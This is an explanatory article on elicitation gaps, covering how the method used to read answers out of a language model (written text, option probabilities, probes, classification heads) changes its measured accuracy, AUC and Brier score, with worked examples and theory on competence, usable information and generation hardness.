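# Elicitation gaps: how the way a language model's answer is read out can hide what it is able to do

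## How an answer is read out of a language model

An elicitation gap is the difference between a language model's score under one way of drawing out its ability and its score under a better one. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. To get an answer from this computation that can be marked right or wrong, an evaluator uses a procedure called a read-out. The evaluator can let the model write and search the text for its answer, compare the probabilities of a few permitted answers, or train a small classifier on the numbers inside the model. With the same weights (the numbers learned in training) and the same questions, a model can score no better than a coin toss under one read-out and well above that under another.

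Organisations that test advanced models for dangerous abilities use the term "elicitation gap". In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) credit Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute with documenting the gap in individual models. Much of that work is about giving the model more help, such as access to a command line, software that lets it work in many steps, or a better prompt. The read-out method is a smaller and less visible part of the same problem, since changing it can change the score while the model and its task stay the same.

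### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At every position in the text, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state. The last layer's hidden state at the last position, h, summarises everything up to that point. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts its length at roughly one thousand to ten thousand numbers. The output layer holds a list of the same length, u(v), for each token v in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the token's logit:

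z(v) = h · u(v)

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set of logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one:

P(v | context) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w))

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, and a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

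The probability of a longer string follows by multiplication, with each token's probability taking the earlier tokens as given:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

If a language model asked who the first US president was gives "George" a probability of 0.5, and then gives "Washington" a probability of 0.9 after "George", the two-token answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Each further token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long answers tend to be less probable than short ones, regardless of their quality.

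The output layer is learned during training, and it can lag behind the hidden states it converts into logits. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B, a small open model, at step 1,000 of its training. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the model's output layer at that step gives "is" a higher logit than "are". The finished model's output layer, applied to the same hidden state, gives "are" the higher logit. The example comes from about the first hundredth of training, so it is weak evidence about finished models. But it shows that a wrong answer can arise in the final multiplication by the output layer, after the network has already computed whether the subject is singular or plural.

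A model trained only on raw text is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn most base models into instruction-tuned models, which respond to requests, by training them further on example conversations and human judgements. Any further training of this sort is called fine-tuning, and it changes the model's weights. Few-shot examples are solved questions that the evaluator places in the prompt before the real one, and they do not change the weights.

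### The read-outs and the access they need

Reading the answer from the text a model writes requires the least access to the model; a chat window is enough. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token, and a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits (the scores that are converted into probabilities) by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. When the text is complete, the evaluator's software searches it for an answer.

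Reading the answer from greedy text can go wrong in two ways that have little to do with the model's ability. The text shows which token ranked highest but not how narrow the margin was, and it may contain no answer that the software recognises. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), a model with eight billion weights was asked to judge 1,200 logical conclusions with a single word, YES or NO, and 113 of its replies contained neither. However, generating text gives the model room for a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer that the answer's tokens can draw on. A read-out that stops at the first token leaves no room for this reasoning.

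An evaluator can use option probabilities to read an answer without having the model write one. The evaluator runs the model up to the point where the answer should begin and compares the probabilities of the permitted answers' first tokens, such as A, B, C and D. If the permitted answers are YES and NO, the comparison reduces to the logit margin, which is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. The evaluator needs the model's log-probabilities (the logarithms of its token probabilities) at that position. The comparison ignores the option mass, which is the total probability of the permitted answers, and the result can depend on which symbols stand for the answers. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) reports that a model trained to answer through capital letters scored 76.1% on Belebele, a four-option reading test, but 59.3% when other symbols replaced the letters at test time.

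Where answers run to several tokens, the evaluator can score each whole string as a continuation of the prompt. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, give the usual form, which divides by length so that long answers do not lose merely for being long:

score(answer) = log P(answer | prompt) / number of tokens in the answer

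This requires log-probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, which many commercial services do not provide. Hu and Levy (2023) report in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that OpenAI withdrew them for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before their paper was accepted. Without them, outside evaluators have to rely on the text the model writes or trust the developer's own figures, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*.

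Biderman and colleagues also compared two common prompt styles on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, nearly all with four options, where guessing earns about 25%. In the first style, the evaluator scores each answer's text as a continuation of the question. In the second, the prompt lists the options under letters. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% in the first style and 26.6%, about chance, in the second. Mixtral-8x7B did better in the second style, scoring 81.3% compared with 56.7% in the first. An evaluator who used only lettered options would have concluded that GPT-NeoX-20B could not do the task at all.

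According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), evaluators more often score probabilities for base models, because these models lack the question-and-answer format that matching written text requires. Once a model has had its later training, evaluators more often match its written answers. A difference in scores between a base model and its instruction-tuned successor may therefore partly reflect the change in read-out method.

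P(True) uses option probabilities to have a model evaluate its own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first had a model propose an answer, such as "George Washington" when asked who the first president was. They then gave the model a second prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the option for "True". These values tended to be near 50% when the prompt contained no examples. Adding a few examples brought them closer to the actual frequency of correct answers, but did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

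A verbalised probability is one that the model writes, such as "80%", when the prompt asks how sure it is. Getting one requires access only to the model's text, but it can give almost no information. In *TASR* (2026), a study of when a question-answering system should stop searching for documents, 96.5% of the confidence scores the models wrote were the same number, 5.

An evaluator with access to the weights can bypass the vocabulary by adding a classification head, a small trained layer that maps the final hidden states to scores for a fixed set of labels. Kadavath and colleagues added one to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, counted the correct ones, and trained the head and the rest of the model together on the results. They had also tried having the model state a percentage, but saw no major gain from it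 in early experiments. Typed decision models, the first of which was Jev, have offered a commercial form of this read-out since September 2026. They return a probability for each option the caller names and produce no text. In the open versions that Azizi and colleagues examined, the input contains a marker for each option, the model computes one number at each marker, and a softmax converts those numbers into probabilities.

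A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, at any layer, while the model itself stays frozen. Researchers often use logistic regression, which relies on a weighted sum of the hidden-state values, so that a good score reflects the hidden states more than the power of the classifier. Probing requires labelled examples and access to the model's internal states. A successful probe shows that a distinction can be decoded from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it.

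### Accuracy, AUC and Brier score

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. It depends on a threshold, the score at which the answer changes from NO to YES.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on choosing a single threshold. The curve plots the share of positives that a classifier catches against the share of negatives that it flags by mistake, as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that AUC is the fraction of all possible pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

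The Brier score judges the probabilities themselves. For each case, take the difference between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false; square it; and average over all N cases:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 every time gets 0.25. A good score requires both a sensible ordering and good calibration, meaning that about 80% of the statements rated at 80% are true. After training on trivia alone, Kadavath and colleagues' classification head ordered arithmetic questions better than trivia questions (AUC 0.93 against 0.86), but its Brier score on arithmetic was worse (0.19 against 0.15) because its probabilities were poorly calibrated. In *TASR*, the written confidence scores had a Brier score of 0.235, hardly better than the 0.246 of an uninformative baseline. A logit margin,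 after the same calibration step, had a score of 0.199.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator shows a model six statements, three true and three false, asks whether each is true, and records the logit margin, which is the YES logit minus the NO logit.

| Statement | Margin | Written answer | Answer with the threshold at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.1 | YES, right | YES, right |
| True | 2.8 | YES, right | YES, right |
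| True | 2.2 | YES, right | YES, right |
| False | 2.5 | YES, wrong | YES, wrong |
| False | 1.4 | YES, wrong | NO, right |
| False | 0.9 | YES, wrong | NO, right |

With greedy decoding, the model writes YES when the margin is above zero and NO when it is below. All six margins are above zero, so the model writes YES every time and scores 50%, the same as a program that ignored the statements. The margins separate true statements from false ones much better. Pairing each of the three true statements with each of the three false ones gives nine pairs, and the true statement has the higher margin in eight of them. In the ninth, the true statement's margin is 2.2 and the false one's is 2.5. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. Raising the threshold for YES from 0 to 2.0 gets five of the six right, or 83%, so the elicitation gap between the two read-outs is 33 percentage points.

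The problem also worsens the Brier score. If YES and NO share all the probability, even the lowest margin, 0.9, gives a false statement a 71% chance of being true, and the six answers together have a Brier score of 0.34, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. Subtracting 2.0 from every margin lowers the score to 0.16. No threshold can fix the pair that is out of order, because subtracting the same amount from every margin leaves their order unchanged. Choosing 2.0 also required knowing the correct answers, which makes the result look better than it should. A fair test sets the threshold on one group of questions and scores the model on another.

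Villuri and colleagues ran such a test and got similar figures. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, 600 valid conclusions and 600 made invalid by a single change of meaning. It answered YES to all 1,200. But its margins had an AUC of 0.89, and a single threshold, set each time on arguments of a different logical form from those being tested, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The chance-level score here came from a misplaced threshold, but such a score can also come from an output layer that misses the internal signal, or from the lack of any signal.

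The same fault appears outside logic exercises. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) compares 11 open models' ratings of 189 clinical interviews with the participants' own questionnaires. In their typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. But for every 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on the questionnaire, Qwen flagged 24 and missed 14 of the 30, while Mistral flagged 80 and missed one. Lin likens such a rater to a "bathroom scale with a misplaced zero". Resetting the thresholds with 40 labelled participants raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. A threshold determines how many people a model flags but has much less effect on which ones, and two recalibrated raters still disagreed about one person in five.

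### Why a wrong reading matters

People who decide whether a model is safe to release want an upper bound on what it can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one whose result is an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve. A score of 50% caused by a misplaced threshold is not an upper bound, because the next user may find a better way to ask. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, putting four solved examples in the prompt raised the small model's score from 50% to 82% without any access to its weights. Someone looking for help with a dangerous task could do the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives this as a reason to test models at the limit of their abilities, and cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five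 to twenty times more training compute would have.

The way an answer is read out can make a model look less capable or more capable than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins nine countries and the European Union, warns about both errors. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that without effective elicitation, evaluators may miss abilities that a model has but does not display under default settings. Elicitation can also overfit, producing a score that holds only for the questions used for tuning. The paper recommends tuning prompts and settings on separate questions and recording what evaluators tried and discarded. A company choosing a model to sort support tickets may also reject a capable one because of a fault that changing one numerical setting would fix.

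Published results often omit details that readers need to check. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. Among the full texts that dealt with reasoning models, which can write out a long chain of thought before they answer, only 21.2% stated whether that reasoning was switched on.

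## What it means for an ability to be present but not expressed

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system can do, its competence, from what it does on a given occasion, its performance. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains it with everyday mistakes. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim", and a listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses has run short of working memory. But an English speaker who understands nothing of a Mandarin sentence lacks the relevant knowledge.

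To tell whether an ability is missing or only hidden, psychologists remove a suspected obstacle and test again. Infants may drop their toys because they don't understand gravity or because they have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed them puppet shows, which require no hand movements, and the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it more credible that the competence was missing. Firestone recommends the same procedure for machines, which often have to choose from a fixed list of labels while people may answer freely.

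### Obstacles that lower a model's score

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid the objection that language models have no "knowledge" by writing about performance and competence instead. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They think researchers who study language models often warn that a model can score well without competence, but seldom that it can score badly despite having it. They call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something else may have caused it.

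Three kinds of cause outside an ability itself can keep a model from expressing it. The first is a test that demands something extra, such as an explicit verdict on which of two sentences is better English. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which asks what a person with outdated information will think or do. A base model that cannot answer in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative endings. The second cause is a limit on how much computation the model performs before it answers. The third is interference between mechanisms inside the network. Researchers have trained small networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division, and found that a network can form a general method for this while memorised answers still spoil its results on new sums.

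Researchers can disagree about which of a task's demands are separate from the ability being tested. Language models do well on puzzles that ask them to continue a pattern of letters, but Lewis and Mitchell found that scores fell when the puzzles used a reordered alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question, but researchers can still dispute whether counting is part of the analogy. If every difficult part of a task could be called auxiliary, a claim of competence could be defended against any failure, so the claim needs positive evidence, such as a higher score once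 the demand is removed.

People's and models' errors should be judged by the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect scores from a network while ignoring the mistakes people make on the same sentences. If the human mistakes are only lapses in performance, rather than signs of a missing ability, some of the model's mistakes may be too.

### Definitions of a capability

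Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they treat language models as non-agents. They identify the model with the function that turns a list of tokens into logits. They treat the prompt, the rule for picking tokens and the tokenizer as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases. On this account, two read-outs of the same weights can test the same capability under different conditions, and a low score under one of them does not show that the model lacks it.

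A simpler definition would require only that the model reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning work with this definition, and reject it as too generous. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly writes 57 without adding the two numbers. Testing many questions rules out luck, but not every coincidence. A supposed expert on Ming vases might pass a test by memorising the labels of all the vases in it, or by sorting them by condition, which happens to match their authenticity.

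Their objection matters for elicitation gaps because a new read-out can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For instance, a probe that identifies correct answers by their length would not be evidence that the model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A score from a trained read-out may also belong to a different model, because a classification head or probe adds weights that the original lacks, and Harding and Sharadin hold that sufficiently complex additions to a model make it a new one.

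### From hidden state to answer

With a YES-or-NO question, it is possible to follow the answer through the model's last steps and see where an ability could be lost. Each logit is the product of the final hidden state h and a token's list u, so the logit margin m is a single product too:

m = h · u(YES) − h · u(NO) = h · d, where d = u(YES) − u(NO)

If the evaluator allows only these two tokens, the sign of the margin m decides the answer. The hidden state, which has a thousand numbers or more, is reduced to the single number m, and m is then reduced to one of two tokens. The first step discards every difference between hidden states that does not lie along the direction d, and the second discards the size of m.

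Neither step can add information about whether the statement is true. Take the best possible rule for guessing the truth from the model's answer. Anyone who has the margin can work out the answer and apply the same rule, and so can guess at least as well. Anyone who has the hidden state can work out the margin. Villuri and colleagues call this the readout bottleneck. It is a case of the data processing inequality, which states that computing on data cannot increase what the data reveal about something else. Writing Y for the truth and I for mutual information, the amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, gives:

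I(Y; h) ≥ I(Y; m) ≥ I(Y; answer)

A made-up model whose hidden state has only two numbers shows the ways in which the answer can fail.

| Hidden state if true | Hidden state if false | Direction d | Margin if true, if false | Written answers | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (0, 1) | 1, −1 | YES, NO | Ability expressed |
| (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | 4, 2 | YES, YES | Miscalibration |
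| (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (1, 0) | 3, 3 | YES, YES | Misalignment |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | any | equal | always the same | Absence |

The written answers score 50% in each of the last three rows, but two further measurements distinguish them. In the miscalibration row, the threshold is misplaced, as in the earlier worked example. The margin has a high AUC, and subtracting a constant from it, here 3, fixes the answers. Any prompt change that recentres the margins may also fix them.

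Under misalignment, a probe has a high AUC and the margin has an AUC near 0.5. The model has computed the distinction, but the output direction does not capture it. Adding a constant to the margin cannot help, because the order of the margins carries no information. Villuri and colleagues predict that recovery then requires access to the model's internal states. Strictly, this prediction applies to one prompt and one pair of answer words, since a new prompt changes h and new answer words change d. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a web page on interpretability from Oliver's Notes, lists several possible causes, including a later component that suppresses the signal, a failure of the remaining layers to move the signal into the output direction, and training to refuse requests. Intervening on the network can distinguish between these causes. For example, if a component is suppressing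 the answer, disabling it should make the answer more probable.

If the ability is absent, both the probe and the margin have a low AUC, and neither recalibration nor internal access should help. The evidence for absence is weaker than the evidence for the other cases, because a different kind of probe might find an ability that this one missed.

Real models can have more than one of these faults, as the small model that answered YES 1,200 times did, and some results fit none of the three. When Villuri and colleagues had models answer with the letters A and B instead of words, a model with four billion weights had a margin AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options, meaning it ranked almost every false conclusion above almost every true one. The model still separated true conclusions from false ones, but in reverse order. Shifting the threshold therefore left accuracy at about 50%, while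 swapping the two letters would have corrected nearly all the rankings.

### More tokens can add computation

This argument limits what an evaluator can learn from the margin at a single position in the text, but not what the model could work out by writing more. A network with 30 layers can perform at most 30 layers of computation in sequence before it writes its first token. Once it has written an intermediate result, that result enters the first layer as input, and the network runs through all its layers again. The hidden state at the later position also draws on the earlier layers' states for the whole preceding text, so it does not depend only on the final hidden state that produced the first token.

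Written reasoning can raise a model's score above the best that any threshold on its first margin allows, without violating the data processing inequality. In a logic exercise, the premises and the conclusion already determine whether the conclusion follows, so the prompt contains all the information about the answer. The model needs computation to extract that information, and generating more tokens provides more computation.

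A model can also do more computation without writing more text. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal processing before it produces a token. In one test sentence, someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to identify what was too big. After a few repetitions it gave "jars" the higher probability, and after more it favoured "glow sticks", the right answer.

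"Present" can mean that the model has already computed the answer at a given position, or that the same weights can compute it if allowed more steps. An ability that appears only when the model writes out its reasoning is present only in the second sense. Harding and Sharadin's definition fits the second sense better, because it treats the way tokens are generated as a background condition. Misalignment and miscalibration concern the first sense.

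### Presence is relative to a decoder

The data processing argument creates a problem, because almost every ability would count as present if there were no limit on the decoder. If the prompt determines the answer, then so does any hidden state that preserves the prompt, including one from the first layer. A large enough decoder, trained on enough labelled examples, could read the question out of that hidden state and learn to solve it. Its high score would show that the decoder had learned logic, but not whether the original model had.

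Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition with such a limit. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's classical theory the messages carry a great deal of information about the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could break the code. To a reader who cannot break it they are worth almost nothing. The definition starts from a family V of permitted decoders. A decoder f receives an input x and assigns a probability to each possible outcome y:

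H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any decoder f in V can achieve

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

The first line measures how badly the best permitted decoder predicts the outcome, and the second measures how much the input improves that prediction. If V contains every possible decoder, the second quantity is Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the other, and a statement is true exactly when they differ. Without any input, the best prediction is a probability of 0.5, which gives an average log loss of 1 bit. A logistic regression on a and b can do no better, because neither number alone predicts the outcome and no weighted sum of the two separates the cases. The usable information is therefore 0 bits. If a later layer adds a third number that is 1 when a and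 b differ and 0 otherwise, the same kind of decoder can predict the truth almost perfectly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the Shannon information is 1 bit in both layers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can hold much information in total but little that is usable if it encodes the answer in a highly nonlinear form.

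Computation can therefore create usable information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), there is no violation, since processing only makes existing information easier to use. The two descriptions are compatible because the inequality holds for Shannon information but not for usable information. This is also why probes of middle layers can succeed where probes of early layers fail, even though the middle layers are computed from the early ones.

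The argument about the margin still holds after this change, because the margin is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. A linear decoder applied to h can compute the margin exactly, so the best linear decoder does at least as well as the margin. A probe trained on a few dozen examples may still do worse, because it has to estimate its weights from those examples. For linear decoders, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. Richer families of decoders can overfit and seem to find information that the hidden state does not contain.

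A claim that an ability is present or absent should therefore specify the decoder used to read it out. Linear probes strictly limit what the decoder can compute, but they can miss a signal that the model stores and uses in nonlinear form. A developer worried that others will retrain the model would need a looser limit, to account for what that training could bring out.

### Ranking an answer and producing one

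A model can rank a correct answer above several wrong ones and still be very unlikely to write it. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of one in a hundred thousand and each of the three listed alternatives even less. It picks the right option every time when the list excludes all other answers, but if asked to write its own answer, it would almost never produce that one.

Greedy decoding can also miss the answer the model gives the highest probability. If a first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.30. Another answer may begin with a token at 0.4 and continue at 0.9, for an overall probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding produces the first answer because its first token is more probable. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that finding the most probable complete text can be hard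 even when each next-token probability is easy to compute.

A deeper reason is that checking a solution can take much less computation than finding one. One multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 are the factors of 8,633, but someone searching for them by trying the primes in order reaches 89 only on the 24th attempt. No known method of factoring numbers hundreds of digits long is practical on ordinary computers. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies this to sentences of the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂". A program can easily produce such sentences by picking the primes first and multiplying them to get m, but a model that has to write m first and then continue one token at a time must factor m.

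Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove that strings can be easy to score but hard to generate left to right. Their strings consist of a logical formula followed by values for its variables, 1 for true and 0 for false, that make the formula true. Scoring a string only requires checking the values, then giving the string zero if they fail and otherwise a weight that depends only on its length. Generating a string is harder because the model has to determine which values can follow the formula. For any formula F, we can add a new variable x at the front and form "x is false, or F is true". Setting x to 0 always satisfies this new formula, but setting x to 1 can satisfy it only if some set of values satisfies F. Determining whether the symbol after the formula can be 1 therefore means determining whether F has a solution, which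 is the satisfiability problem, SAT.

SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input's length. Lin and colleagues assume that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve when given a stored string of polynomial size for each input length. The stored string corresponds to a model's weights, and the definition sets no limit on the computation used to find it. Under this assumption, no amount of training lets an ordinary language model match the distribution unless its size or running time grows faster than any polynomial. Within those limits, the model cannot even approximate the next-symbol probabilities to within a constant factor.

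Several beliefs about hard problems fell in autumn 2026, including one about SAT. The exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard form of the problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables n. As the blog post Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, OpenAI published an algorithm for formulas with n variables and m clauses, each clause of a fixed maximum length, that runs in time

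(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the hypothesis. Both algorithms also count the solutions. In Lin and colleagues' construction, the next-symbol probability is the share of solutions that begin with 1, so a program can now compute it for such formulas in less than exponential time.

That is still far from polynomial time. A polynomial nᶜ equals 2 raised to the power c log n, while the exponent in the new bound grows almost as fast as n. The bound therefore doesn't contradict the assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly, and the theorem that rests on this assumption is unaffected. If the assumption were false, a hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse to its second level, which few theorists expect. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result from the weaker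 assumption that P is not equal to NP. It shows that filtering a language model's output with an easily computed test can produce a distribution whose set of possible texts no efficient language model can match exactly.

An ordinary language model scores a whole string by multiplying next-token probabilities. Lin and colleagues prove that any such model that gives every valid string some probability must rank some invalid string at least as high as a valid one. This limit applies to string scores as well as written answers, so the theorem does not imply that option probabilities will reveal more. With a question such as P(True), however, the model receives the complete candidate before judging it and needs only enough computation to check it.

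Hidden text can help with generation if it comes before the visible text. For example, a model could choose two primes in a hidden passage and then write their product m and its factors. Hidden text placed after the visible text adds no power. A hidden passage of polynomial length also does not make every hard question easy, since a model that receives m from someone else still has to factor it. The theorem shows that success at judging proposed answers does not, in general, imply the ability to find them. However, it concerns specially constructed distributions and inputs of unlimited length, so an evaluator cannot use it to determine whether a particular model will fail on a particular exam.

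## Word probabilities and prompted judgements in tests of grammar and plausibility

Linguists study a speaker's grammar by asking whether a sentence sounds right. Researchers can ask a language model the same question, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to a correct and an incorrect version of the sentence. Hu and Levy compared these two methods systematically in 2023, and a dispute about whether language models know grammar has since depended largely on which method researchers choose.

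Hu and Levy's opening example is "The keys to the cabinet". In the direct method, the model receives only these words, and the researcher compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. In the prompted method, the model receives the same words quoted in a prompt with the question "What word is most likely to come next?", and the researcher compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" after the question. A model that did the prompted task perfectly would give the same probabilities as in the direct method, but it would also have to interpret the question and report on a sentence. Hu and Levy call this a metalinguistic judgement, meaning a judgement about language.

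Both methods use the probabilities the model assigns to the options, and neither has the model write an answer. A difference between the two scores therefore comes from the question, since there is no written text to extract an answer from.

### Four experiments on six models

| Experiment | Materials | Direct method | Prompted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 openings of news articles | Probability of the actual last word | The same, after a request for the next word |
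| Word comparison | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview" | Which last word is more probable | The same, after a question naming both words |
| Sentence judgement | 735 pairs, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" | Which sentence is more probable | "Yes" or "No" for each sentence alone |
| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is more probable | "1" or "2", with both sentences in the prompt |

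Each prompt was a simple question, an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant", or a more complex question that put more text between the sentence and the answer. The six models, all now outdated, were three sizes of Flan-T5, an open model with 80 million to 3 billion weights, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 era (text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003).

The direct method scored best in nearly every case. In word prediction, the smallest Flan-T5 did best with the instruction, and the largest did fairly well with the complex question, as did the two davinci models when comparing words. In the grammar experiments, prompted accuracy rose when the prompt showed both sentences of a pair, at least for the models that scored above chance.

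The sentence-judgement experiment favours the direct method, which only has to rank the correct sentence above its partner. The prompted method has to put each sentence on the right side of a fixed threshold between "Yes" and "No", so a misplaced threshold can lower its score. Sentence comparison removes this disadvantage, and the direct method still scored higher in English.

Hu and Levy also measured how closely the two methods agreed on individual items. For each pair, they took the difference between the two log-probabilities under each method and correlated these differences across pairs. For word prediction, they instead correlated the log-probabilities of the actual last word. Agreement was highest for word prediction with a simple prompt. It generally fell as the task became less like predicting a word and as the prompt put more text between the sentence and the answer.

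A small test in Mandarin Chinese gave the opposite result, which shows that direct measurement can also hide an ability. On sentence comparison, text-davinci-003 scored about 0.6 with the direct method and 0.8 with the prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may estimate the probability of an isolated Chinese sentence poorly and benefit from the Chinese text in the prompt.

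### Task demands and the size of the model

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested, much like the auxiliary demands that Millière and Rathkopf describe. For example, turning sums into word problems adds a demand for reading to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Such demands hinder young children more than older ones. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether they also hinder small models more than large ones.

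They tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and made two comparisons. The first compared production, where the model writes its answer, with forced choice, where the researcher compares the probabilities of listed answers. One task was to complete a grid of digits, and the other was to solve puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. The second comparison repeated Hu and Levy's test of prompted judgements against direct probabilities, for word prediction and grammar.

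For the three tasks scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, where p is the share of correct answers:

gap = log(p / (1 − p)) with low demands − log(p / (1 − p)) with high demands

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 75% counts the same as a rise from 75% to 90%, because each triples the odds of a correct answer. This matters when comparing a weak model with a strong one that has little room left to improve.

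The gap tended to shrink as models grew. The statistical test supported this for the digit grids, word prediction and grammar, but not for the puzzles with tempting answers. However, the Pythia models' gaps barely changed with size on the two reasoning tasks, and the Pythia and OLMo models stayed near chance on prompted grammar questions at every size tested.

Training had a similar effect. Hu and Frank tested ten saved versions of OLMo 7B from different points in its training. On the digit grids, scores improved earlier in forced choice than in production. In word prediction, direct scores soon levelled off at a high value while prompted scores were still rising. A researcher who used only the more demanding test would have concluded that the ability appears later in training, or in larger models, than it does.

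Forced choice can also make a model look more capable than it is, and whether it is harder than producing an answer depends partly on who chooses the options. On the puzzles, small models gave the correct answer slightly more probability than the tempting one, but gave far more to odd answers that were not on the list. Hu and Frank also cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing between options, and suggest that deliberately difficult wrong options may explain the result.

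### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

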